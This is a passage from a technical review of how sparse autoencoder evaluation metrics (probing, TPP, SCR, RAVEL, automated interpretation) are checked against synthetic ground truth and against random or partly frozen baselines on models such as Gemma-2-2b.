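GT-F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. The researcher matches each latent to the feature closest to its decoder direction, this time allowing several latents to share a feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. Their combination is

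F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a latent fires on 100 inputs, its feature is present on 80, and both are true of 60. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. GT-F1 is the average F1 over latents.

GT-F1 and GT-MCC can rank SAEs differently. Raising an SAE's L0 makes its latents fire more often, including when their features are absent, which lowers precision. In Chanin's panel, GT-F1 fell steadily as L0 rose in four of the five architectures, but in Matryoshka SAEs it peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. GT-MCC rose gently or levelled off over the same range. Someone who wants accurate directions would therefore choose a higher L0 than someone who wants latents that fire accurately.

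Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got their best SAE F1, about 0.88, from Matryoshka SAEs. They also trained linear probes on the vectors, using labels for the 4,096 most common features, and these probes averaged an F1 of 0.974. So a linear classifier can extract most of the information needed to detect these features, and the SAEs don't recover all of it.

### Reconstruction can improve while recovery gets worse

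These measures can be used to check reconstruction, the proxy that papers on new SAEs have relied on most. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs of five types at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five training seeds each. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but did badly on GT-MCC and GT-F1. Matryoshka SAEs had the best GT-MCC and GT-F1 despite poor explained variance. Someone choosing between these two types by reconstruction would pick the one that recovers features less well.

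To find out why, they varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. This lowered explained variance for every other type of SAE, as expected, but raised it for Matching Pursuit, even though its GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell. They concluded that Matching Pursuit uses accidental overlap between directions to improve reconstruction without learning the features.

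A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a Matching Pursuit SAE, which fits one latent at a time to the remainder of the input, has 4,096 random decoder directions. In 1,536 dimensions, the direction closest to a random remainder has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it, so fitting that latent removes 0.09², or a little under 1%, of the squared error. In 256 dimensions, the closest direction has a similarity of about 0.22 and removes about 5%. After 25 steps, the SAE has removed about 20% of the squared error in the larger space and about 70% in the smaller one, without learning anything.

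Another synthetic test also shows that SAEs with similar reconstruction can recover very different shares of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with no hierarchy or correlation. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20, and counted a feature as recovered if any latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%.

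Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports an even larger gap on a synthetic problem with nested features. In 200 training runs, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical feature's closest latent had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7, and no run recovered all the features. The SAEs also activated about ten times as many latents as there were active features. Good reconstruction is less surprising with so many active latents, and comparing L0 with the true sparsity, if it were known, would have revealed the problem here.

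These results show that reconstruction can mislead when architectures work in different ways, but not how well it ranks close variants of one architecture at the same L0. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs scored similarly on reconstruction, GT-MCC and GT-F1, so reconstruction didn't mislead there. Chanin's tables of correlations with ground truth cover probing, TPP and SCR but omit reconstruction, although he could have computed it on the same SAEs.

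### How the audit tests probing, TPP and SCR

Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on SynthSAEBench data. They cover five architectures (standard, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) at seven L0 levels from 15 to 45. He also used four control SAEs. Three are damaged versions of the JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 25. The first has random weights, the second has random weights and a threshold that restores the L0 to about 25, and the third has its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The fourth control is an oracle whose decoder directions are the first 4,096 true features and whose latents take exactly the right values, so its GT-MCC and GT-F1 are both 1.

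The features are numbered from most to least common, and Chanin assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the first 4,096. He calls these in-range and the other 12,288 out-of-range. The out-of-range features serve as a negative control. If a metric appears to measure an SAE's quality using features the SAE has no latents for, it may be measuring something else.

Each metric needed a synthetic version of its tasks:

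- Sparse probing has 92 yes-or-no tasks. Some test for one feature, and others test for a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". The combinations stand in for human concepts that don't match a single feature, such as the letter L, which might be a capital or a lowercase feature.
- TPP has 60 groups of four siblings from the bottom level of the trees, half of them in range. The siblings play the part of four professions.
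- SCR has 9 to 12 pairs of a target feature and a spurious one, depending on the random seed. Some members of a pair are single features and others are "either of these two features". The two members come from different trees, because features in the same tree may be unable to fire independently.

SCR has no out-of-range control because two rare features almost never fire together. Chanin required at least 100 examples of each combination of target and spurious feature among 60,000 vectors. To meet this requirement, two features that fire independently and equally often must each fire on about 4% of inputs. The average feature in the model fires on only about 0.2%, so the SCR tasks use some of the most common features.

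The TPP tasks use much rarer features. The upper three levels of the trees take up the first 2,688 feature numbers, so the in-range groups at the bottom level must come from the last 1,408 in-range features. This may put TPP at a disadvantage, because it tests SAEs on features with few training examples, while GT-MCC averages over all of the SAEs' latents.

### How well the scores follow ground truth

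Chanin compared rankings by Spearman correlation, which is +1 if a metric ranks the SAEs in the same order as ground truth, −1 if it reverses the order, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. These are his results for the 35 trained SAEs, leaving out the controls:

| Task | Latents used or deleted | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single in-range feature | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
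| | 4 | +0.76 | +0.46 |
| | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing, in-range combinations | 1 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| | 4 | +0.68 | +0.37 |
| | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, in-range groups | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| | 100 | +0.46 | −0.57 |
| | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing does best, following GT-MCC at every setting. Its correlation for single out-of-range features is between 0.01 and 0.23, as expected if the negative control works. But it stops distinguishing between SAEs well before they are perfect. With 16 latents, accuracy on single in-range features is above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while GT-MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. Ranking SAEs by accuracy differences of less than 0.01 is unlikely to be reliable when measurements are noisy.

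This saturation may be less of a problem in practice. Chanin treats 16 latents as the standard setting for the synthetic tasks, but SAEBench uses 1, 2 or 5. Tasks that test for one feature are also nearly the easiest kind for a probe, and for tasks that test for combinations of features, the correlation is highest at 16 latents. Real concepts are probably closer to combinations, although nobody knows how close.

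TPP's score is unrelated to GT-MCC when TPP deletes ten latents, the setting Chanin treats as standard. The score's correlation with GT-F1 is −0.69, so SAEs whose latents fire more accurately tend to score lower. The score correlates better with GT-MCC on out-of-range groups (+0.42) than on in-range ones. Chanin suspects TPP picks up some sort of mixing between in-range and out-of-range features.

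SCR's correlation depends on how many latents it deletes. With 10 deleted, the correlation is +0.65, about the same as for probing with one latent. It stays positive up to 20, the setting that the SAEBench paper emphasizes, then falls to −0.31 at 50 and −0.64 at 500. At the largest settings, better SAEs tend to get worse scores. This makes some sense because a good SAE needs only a few latents for the spurious feature, so when SCR deletes 500, the rest will include latents that the probe needs for its target.

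But deleting 500 latents removes 12% of the latents in an SAE with 4,096 and less than 1% in one with 65,536. So the synthetic results are a reason to distrust SCR at large settings, but we can't use them to tell where it starts to fail on a language model. SCR also falls during training on real activations at these settings, which is separate evidence against using them.

Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either GT-MCC or GT-F1, since both are legitimate measures of quality. Single-feature probing with 16 latents therefore passes on GT-MCC, even though its correlation with GT-F1 is slightly negative. TPP passes when it deletes 500 latents. SCR passes on both measures when it deletes ten, so his recommendation to avoid SCR must rest on its other problems.

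A metric could also pass only because it depends on how many latents fire. Each architecture appears at seven L0 levels, and GT-MCC tends to rise with L0 while GT-F1 tends to fall, so such a metric might correlate with one of the two. Ranking the architectures separately at each L0 would rule this out, but the correlations in the table pool all seven levels.

### The oracle and the shuffled decoder

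With ten latents deleted, the perfect oracle scores lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, though it should rank first.

The oracle's incompleteness is a weak defence of SCR, because the missing features should make little difference to the score. As Shi and colleagues point out, the oracle contains only 4,096 of the 16,384 features. It leaves the contribution of the others to the activation vector unexplained. However, all of SCR's tasks use in-range features, for which the oracle has exact latents, and SAEBench's version of SCR adds back the reconstruction error.

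The cause may instead be the biased probe's threshold. Suppose the probe adds 1 if the target feature is present and 1 if the spurious feature is present, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Its training data contain only inputs with both features (total 2) or neither (total 0), so any threshold between 0 and 2 fits them perfectly. The balanced test set contains equal numbers of inputs with both features, only the target feature, only the spurious feature, and neither.

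- With a threshold of 0.9, the probe is wrong only on inputs with just the spurious feature, so it gets 75% right. Deleting the spurious feature exactly makes it 100% right, and SCR is 1.
- With a threshold of 1.1, the probe is wrong only on inputs with just the target, so it also gets 75% right. Deleting the spurious feature exactly now brings every input that contains the target down to a total of 1, which is below the threshold. Accuracy falls to 50%, and SCR is −1.

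A small difference in the probe can therefore determine whether an SAE that isolates the spurious feature perfectly gets the best possible score or a very bad one. Real probes are messier than the ones in this example, and SCR deletes ten latents instead of one. But the example is consistent with another finding by Chanin, that SCR depends on how the probe is trained. Raising the batch size from 16 to 64 lowered SCR's correlation with GT-MCC from +0.79 to +0.54 on the panel with controls, using one task seed.

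The shuffled SAE has exactly the same GT-MCC as the original, even though its latents now add the wrong directions. This is because GT-MCC compares the set of decoder directions with the set of true features, regardless of which latent each direction belongs to. On Gemma-2-2b, SCR and TPP scores collapsed after this kind of damage. If they do the same on synthetic data, including the shuffled SAE in a correlation with GT-MCC will count against them, even though their low scores are correct. GT-F1 should detect the damage, because it checks whether a latent fires when the feature that matches its direction is present.

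### Changing the synthetic model

A correlation on one synthetic model might depend on that model's particular settings. Chanin therefore repeated the tests on three altered versions, training five new SAEs on each. These are the correlations with GT-MCC among trained SAEs, for single in-range features with 16 latents in probing and ten deleted latents in SCR:

| Synthetic model | Trained SAEs | Probing | SCR |
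|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35 | +0.49 | +0.65 |
| Magnitudes vary 2.5 times as much | 5 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Features fire half as often | 5 | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| Features fire 1.5 times as often | 5 | +1.00 | −0.10 |

Chanin argues that SCR's swing from +0.90 to −0.10 is too large for the random choice of tasks to explain, and cites it as one of his reasons for avoiding the metric. Elsewhere in the paper, he says more cautiously that the swing combines real differences between the models with noise from using a single task seed.

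The small number of SAEs is a bigger problem. With only five, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to +0.90. If SCR's true correlation were +0.65 on all of these models, 95% of samples of five SAEs would give a value between about −0.6 and +0.98, by a rough standard approximation. Both +0.90 and −0.10 are well within this range, so the difference between them is weak evidence that SCR behaves differently on different models.

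Chanin also treats probing and SCR differently, although their correlations of 0.00 and −0.10 come from panels of the same size. He attributes probing's 0.00 to an irregular relationship between GT-MCC and L0 on that model and says that it doesn't count against probing. That may be correct, but a similar irregularity could explain SCR's result.

TPP appears to track ground truth better on the altered models than on the standard one. With the controls included, its correlation for in-range groups is +0.18 on the standard model and between +0.65 and +0.77 on the altered models. These figures probably overstate how well TPP tracks ground truth, because four of the nine SAEs in each altered panel are controls, and a metric can raise its correlation just by ranking the oracle above the randomized SAEs.

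The altered models raise a concern about the negative control. When features fire more often or vary more in magnitude, probing's correlation for single out-of-range features rises from +0.23 to about +0.7. Chanin attributes this to in-range latents that correlate with the out-of-range features, which a probe can use as substitutes. So a good probing score for a concept doesn't prove that the SAE has a latent for it.

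### Whether the results carry over to language models

All of this evidence depends on data in which every feature is exactly one fixed direction, and some concepts in language models may not work this way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and say that nobody knows the right number of features, amount of correlation or depth of hierarchy to give the synthetic data. They also warn that real networks may have properties that no one has thought to include.

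The first of their two defences of the benchmark is that it is an easy case. SAEs are designed for linear features, so an SAE that fails when all the features are linear is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is good for SAEs but weaker for metrics. SCR was designed for labelled text, and a synthetic imitation of it could fail because of how the researcher built the tasks. Success on easy data also doesn't show that a metric will work on harder data.

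The other defence is that the benchmark reproduces earlier findings from language models. Matryoshka SAEs do well on feature metrics despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on feature metrics. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs perform about equally. SAEs make worse classifiers than supervised probes, and a higher L0 raises recall but lowers precision. It would be surprising if data that had nothing in common with real activations produced all of these patterns by chance.

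However, some of these patterns were measured with the same metrics that the audit tests on the benchmark. The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are better on language models comes largely from SAEBench, where SCR was one of the two metrics that separated them most clearly. If the synthetic data is credible because it agrees with SAEBench, then using it to reject SCR removes part of the reason to trust it. The comparison with supervised probes doesn't have this problem, because it needs only labelled text. The generator's designers also included hierarchy and correlation because earlier work had linked them to SAE failures, so similar failures on the synthetic data are weaker evidence that the data is realistic.

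The ranking of SAEs can depend on the generator too. Matryoshka SAEs do best on SynthSAEBench, and they still did best when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlation strength, firing rates and hierarchy depth. Standard SAEs, however, had the best GT-MCC when magnitudes varied a lot. On Korznikov and colleagues' data, Matryoshka SAEs were among the three architectures that recovered few features. When every feature fired equally often, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK SAEs recovered 3 out of 3,200.

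Several differences could explain this. Korznikov and colleagues used data without the hierarchy that Matryoshka SAEs are built for, packed their features much more tightly, and gave the SAEs as many latents as there were features. Shi and colleagues add that the two groups count recovery differently, since Korznikov and colleagues allow one latent to count for several features, and warn against treating the percentages as the same measure. If real activations resemble Korznikov and colleagues' data in the relevant ways, a metric that favours Matryoshka SAEs could agree with SynthSAEBench but be wrong about SAEs trained on real activations.

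More generators and more independent tests would help. Shi and colleagues point out that the benchmark and the audit have the same first author. Other researchers have started to use SynthSAEBench with different settings. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) turns off the scaling of child features by their parents and includes SAEs with all 16,384 latents. Repeating the audit's tests at that width would allow the use of an oracle that contains every feature.

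Automated interpretation and RAVEL can't be tested on synthetic vectors, because automated interpretation needs text that a language model can describe and RAVEL needs a language model whose answers can change. The evidence for both has to come entirely from real models, where researchers know at most some of the true features. The synthetic probing tasks also follow the plain version of the probing metric, so Chanin's table has no separate correlation for sae-probes, which he rates as the most reliable metric.

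## Checks on real models where part of the answer is known

A researcher who breaks a working SAE on purpose knows that the broken version is worse than the original. If a metric gives both the same score, it doesn't detect the damage. This test works on real language models, so researchers can also use it to check automated interpretation and RAVEL.

### Two broken SAEs

Chanin broke a public JumpReLU SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b in two ways. The SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 125. The first control is the SAE with shuffled decoder directions that showed which metrics depend only on the encoder. For the second, he replaced the weights with random ones and chose a single threshold for all latents that brought the L0 back to about 125. These are the average scores over three evaluation seeds:

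| Metric | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

To save computing time, he used fewer datasets and latents than SAEBench normally does. The scores are therefore comparable with one another but not with those in his other tables.

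The first three metrics ignore the decoder. This matters a lot to someone who wants to change a model's behaviour by adding or removing a latent's direction, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to detect French text, because detection needs only the encoder.

RAVEL's drop is only weak evidence that the metric can distinguish separated attributes from entangled ones. The broken SAEs score 0.29, well below the 0.5 for an intervention that does nothing, so they probably reconstruct too badly for the model to give either city's facts. Explained variance would have revealed the same damage. SCR and TPP cancel the reconstruction error, so poor reconstruction can't explain their drops.

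Chanin's figures don't support his description of TPP's drop as well outside the noise. The drop is 0.042, and the intact SAE's TPP score has a standard deviation of 0.029 across seeds. With three seeds per SAE, this difference wouldn't be significant in an ordinary t-test.

The random SAE's score is the baseline for each metric. On sparse probing, random weights score 0.744, while guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task would score 0.5. Random weights do better than guessing because the activation vector already contains information about the label, and some of the 16,384 random readouts will correlate with the label by chance. A score of 0.80 is therefore only about halfway between the random SAE's score and the intact one's. On automated interpretation, the random SAE scores 0.694, close to the 0.71 that a judge can get by always answering "no".

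A metric can detect this kind of damage and still rank good SAEs badly. SCR clearly passes the shuffled-decoder test, even though it scored the perfect oracle too low on synthetic data. Conversely, sae-probes, the metric Chanin rates most highly, can't detect a shuffled decoder.

### Baselines that are only partly random

Korznikov and colleagues used controls that are harder to tell from a trained SAE. In their synthetic test, most architectures had recovered few features despite good reconstruction, and the features they did recover were almost all among the most frequent. The researchers wanted to know whether the usual metrics would reveal such a failure on real activations. They trained SAEs in which one part was random and couldn't learn freely:

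- In the frozen decoder baseline, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE trains.
- In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, the decoder directions start out random and can move. After each training step, the procedure pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting value has fallen below 0.8.
- In the frozen encoder baseline, the encoder directions keep their random starting values, while the thresholds and the decoder train.

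Each SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and 73,728 latents, and others used layer 19 and Llama-3-8B, a larger open model from Meta. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
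| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. In their main comparisons, the baselines score 0.79 against the trained SAEs' 0.85 for reconstruction, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. But the reconstruction and RAVEL scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline does this well on all three. The frozen decoder gets only 0.554 on RAVEL, not far above the 0.5 for doing nothing.

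For automated interpretation, the researchers tested 200 latents per SAE on 100 text sequences each, half of which activated the latent. Random guessing is right 50% of the time, so the scores are harder to inflate than SAEBench's. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

The frozen encoder is the relevant control for probing and automated interpretation. In both decoder baselines, the encoder can learn freely and may really have learned to detect concepts, so high scores there don't show that the metric is bad. Freezing the encoder lowers the probing score at k = 1 from 0.721 to 0.638, about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from single raw entries of the activation vector.

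One result suggests a problem with probing. The soft-frozen SAE can learn more than the frozen-decoder SAE, but it scores lower at both values of k. The constraint may make the encoder worse, or probing may rank these two SAEs wrongly. Without ground truth, we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

Fully trained SAEs beat the baselines in most of the significance tests too. Across the two models and three layers, they were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing at k = 1, and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The gap was not significant in 19 of the 60 comparisons on probing and RAVEL, which is nearly a third, though Korznikov and colleagues describe it as roughly a quarter. With three seeds per SAE, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

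Outside layer 12, fully trained BatchTopK SAEs also scored too low on RAVEL to beat the baselines by much. They scored 0.512 on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2b and 0.533 on Llama-3-8B, barely more than an intervention that does nothing, while the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52. Because no SAE in the comparison did well, these results provide little evidence about whether RAVEL can distinguish a good SAE from a partly random one.

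The researchers also ran the baselines for TopK SAEs. TopK recovered by far the most features in their synthetic test, but on Gemma-2-2b its frozen versions were as competitive as those of other architectures. They infer that TopK's advantage is an artefact of simple synthetic data. However, TopK SAEs may also recover more features on real activations without the metrics reflecting it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the metrics are the only evidence about the Gemma SAEs.

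### How far a soft-frozen direction can turn

The soft-frozen decoder is the most surprising baseline, because its directions seem almost random but it does as well as a trained SAE on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues argue mathematically that it can't be learning features. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value can point exactly along a feature only if it started that close. They calculate that, with 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the chance of any direction starting close enough to a given feature is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the good scores come from efficient combinations of nearly random directions.

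This argument rules out exact alignment, but partial alignment is easy. The cosine similarity between a random direction and a given feature is roughly normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of

1/√2304 ≈ 0.021

The closest of 73,728 directions should have a similarity of about 0.09, which is an angle of 85 degrees. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, so training can turn this direction up to 37 degrees towards the feature. That leaves 48 degrees, and the similarity becomes

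cos 48° ≈ 0.67

Even a direction that starts perpendicular to the feature can reach a similarity of 0.6. The trained SAEs in Chanin's synthetic panel had an average similarity to their matched features of 0.56 to 0.79. The comparison is loose, because the synthetic data has fewer dimensions and 0.67 is only an upper limit. Nobody can measure how much of the permitted turn goes towards real features. But the soft-frozen SAE could have learned a good deal, so the metrics shouldn't be expected to score it near the bottom, where a random SAE belongs.

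It would still recover essentially no features by the synthetic test's criterion, which requires a similarity above 0.8. Whether its high scores on the metrics are wrong therefore depends on whether partial recovery should count.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. The same calculation gives the highest similarity that the closest direction could reach under each limit:

| Minimum similarity to start | Highest possible similarity to a feature | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | RAVEL |
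|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0.09 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The frozen decoder in the last row uses uniformly random directions, as the soft-frozen decoder does at the start of training. The frozen decoder in the earlier table used directions that resemble the real activations, which improved its reconstruction.

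RAVEL scores fall as training is allowed to change the decoder directions less, as expected for a metric that depends on the decoder. The first three scores are close enough that chance could explain their order, but the frozen decoder's score is clearly lower. Probing scores show no such trend, which is less surprising because probing doesn't use the decoder.

The researchers chose the 0.8 limit after tracking a JumpReLU SAE during ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most decoder directions had moved little. After 10%, the decoder directions' similarities to their starting directions were concentrated near 0.8. The researchers call this lazy training. But a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to the 37-degree turn calculated above, so a soft-frozen SAE may be better described as one that stopped training early than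 as a random one.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Chanin's random SAE scored lower on all six metrics, while Korznikov and colleagues report that partly random SAEs are nearly as good as trained ones. The main difference is how much training the controls had. Chanin's had none apart from the choice of a threshold, whereas Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens with one part held fixed or restricted.

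Where the two studies used similar controls, they got similar results. Both scored a JumpReLU SAE with a random encoder on sparse probing at k = 5. The score fell from 0.858 to 0.744 in Chanin's study and from 0.843 to 0.747 in Korznikov and colleagues' study. The match is partly luck, because the SAEs had different widths and the tasks weren't identical. Although the drops are almost the same, Chanin writes that the score crashes, while Korznikov and colleagues call the baseline competitive.

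On RAVEL, the two random encoders score about 0.29 and 0.62. The difference also makes sense, because the frozen-encoder SAE has a trained decoder that can rebuild much of the activation vector.

So the metrics can usually separate a trained SAE from one that learned nothing, but the gap to a partly trained SAE is often small. Korznikov and colleagues recommend measuring that gap for every new architecture, in four steps:

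1. Train all three baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE.
2. Score the baselines with every metric that supports the claim that the new SAE learned meaningful features.
3. Repeat this with several seeds where possible.
4. Report the gap on each metric, rather than a single verdict of pass or fail.

One of their SAEs takes about 12 hours to train on a high-end GPU, so adding three baselines raises the training time for each seed to about 48 hours. A researcher with less computing time could train only the baseline that fits the metric. The frozen encoder is more useful for probing and automated interpretation, and the frozen decoder for RAVEL. Measures of agreement between training runs also need a random baseline.

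### SAEs trained on random language models

Another control randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. The idea comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018), which replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones and found that some saliency maps barely changed. Those maps can't explain the classifier's decisions, because they barely depend on what it learned.

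Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models of many sizes, and randomized the weights in several ways. In many settings, SAEs trained on the random models got automated interpretation and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the real models.

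This is compatible with Chanin's result that automated interpretation gives a random SAE a low score, because the SAEs that Heap and colleagues scored were fully trained. A random language model probably still gives different words different activation vectors, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on the word "river". The description "the word river" would then predict very well when the latent fires.

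In that case the score correctly reflects that the latent has a simple description, but it isn't evidence of what the language model learned, because the model learned nothing. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely scoring randomized models and developing measures of how abstract a latent's concept is. A latent for irony is harder to explain as a by-product of the input text than a latent for a single word.

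Their result also limits what comparisons with the frozen baselines can prove. Even if a new SAE beats all three on automated interpretation, its latents might reflect the text rather than the model. Training the same SAE on a randomized copy of the model would test this.

### Testing the scores given to explanations

Automated interpretation depends on a formula for comparing a description with a latent's activity. Researchers can test the formula by changing the labels in a way that should lower the score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) did this for neurons in ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to recognize types of places. One test removes labels from images that contain a concept, and the other adds labels to images that don't. These are the percentages of cases in which each score went down, for the final layer:

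| Formula | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 0% | 100% |
| F1 | 57% | 99% |
| Correlation | 99% | 99% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |

A good formula should respond to both changes. Recall doesn't respond to extra labels because it measures the share of a neuron's active images that have the label. If a neuron fires only on kitchens, labelling every image "kitchen" leaves recall at 100%, so a vague description can get a perfect score. Accuracy has the opposite weakness. Correlation and cosine similarity pass both tests. F1 also passed both on an earlier layer of the same network, so one layer isn't enough to judge a formula.

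SAEBench uses accuracy to score automated interpretation. The weakness is probably milder there, because at least 4 of the 14 test sequences activate the latent. A description that misses two of four such sequences gets 2 of the 14 answers wrong. In ordinary text, where most latents are almost always off, the same mistake would hardly affect accuracy.

The test items can also reveal the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored test results on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE latents and their descriptions. In each test, a language model reads a description and a short text with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The texts that activate a latent are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the middle token has the strongest activation.

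Chen therefore tried a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Chen scored it by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on activating texts and the accuracy on the others, so random guessing scores about 0.5. On 500 random latents from the small language model GPT-2, the rule scored 0.979, and a second rule based only on the number of marks scored 0.969. The language models that read the descriptions averaged 0.838.

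The 0.979 is somewhat uncertain. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the site's code and had to infer which version of the code produced them. If the marks on non-activating texts were in random places instead, the rule would get 0.880. This uncertainty doesn't affect the other rule, because the number of marks doesn't depend on their positions.

A rule can do well even if the language models did not use the same shortcut. Three language models each judged 11 activating texts in which the middle token was unmarked, and each accepted 9 or 10. If the models had relied on the middle token, they should have rejected these texts. The sample is small, and Chen leaves open whether the models used the number of marks.

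The shortcut also matters less for comparing latents than for judging a single latent's score. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, to predict how strongly each token would activate a latent. The predictions had an average correlation with actual activity of 0.478 on Neuronpedia's texts and 0.331 on passages cut at random positions. But the two sets of scores ranked 49 latents in broadly similar orders (Spearman correlation 0.73), and a test planned in advance did not show that the shortcut changed the ranking.

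Shuffling the descriptions is a simple control for this problem. When Chen gave Jev the description of a different latent, Jev's correlation on the randomly cut passages fell from 0.331 to 0.013. This is good evidence that the original score depended on the description. Chen recommends also reporting the best score a rule can get without using the description.

Rules based on marks can't be applied in SAEBench because its texts are unmarked. Its texts are also centred, with the strongest activation on the middle token in 180 of the 200 that Chen checked, but the judge only has to predict whether a text activates the latent. The controls on real SAEs are more relevant to SAEBench's scores than the 0.979 figure.

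### Concepts that people have labelled

The other approach is to use a setting where people already know some of the relevant concepts. In 2024, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues did this with chess and Othello models in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*. The board state is known at every move, so they could look for latents that match facts such as "there is a knight on F3". Also in 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda used sentences in which a model must work out which of two people receives something. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, they built directions from labels for this task and compared SAEs with them.

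Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used photographs instead of text. The CUB dataset has pictures of birds labeled for 312 attributes, such as belly pattern, and the COCO dataset has everyday scenes labeled for the objects in them. The researchers trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the activations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2.

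Their first score, MATCHScore, measures whether latents fire on the right images. For each attribute, the simple version finds the latent with the highest F1. Another version can combine up to three latents:

1. It picks the latent that best matches the labelled images.
2. It sets aside the images on which this latent fires.
3. It picks the latent that best matches the labelled images that remain.
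4. It stops when another latent no longer improves the F1 of the whole group.

The combined version helps when an SAE splits a concept across several latents. Suppose ten latents each detect a different breed of dog perfectly, and all ten breeds are equally common. The best single latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 for "dog", so its F1 is 0.18. Three latents combined have a recall of 0.3 and an F1 of 0.46.

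A latent can match an attribute only because the attribute tends to appear with something else, such as water behind a certain kind of bird. The second score, TAPAScore, tests for this with pairs of images that differ in one attribute. The researchers used an image generator to change, say, a solid breast to a spotted one while keeping the bird's pose and background, then checked the results. The score is

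TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

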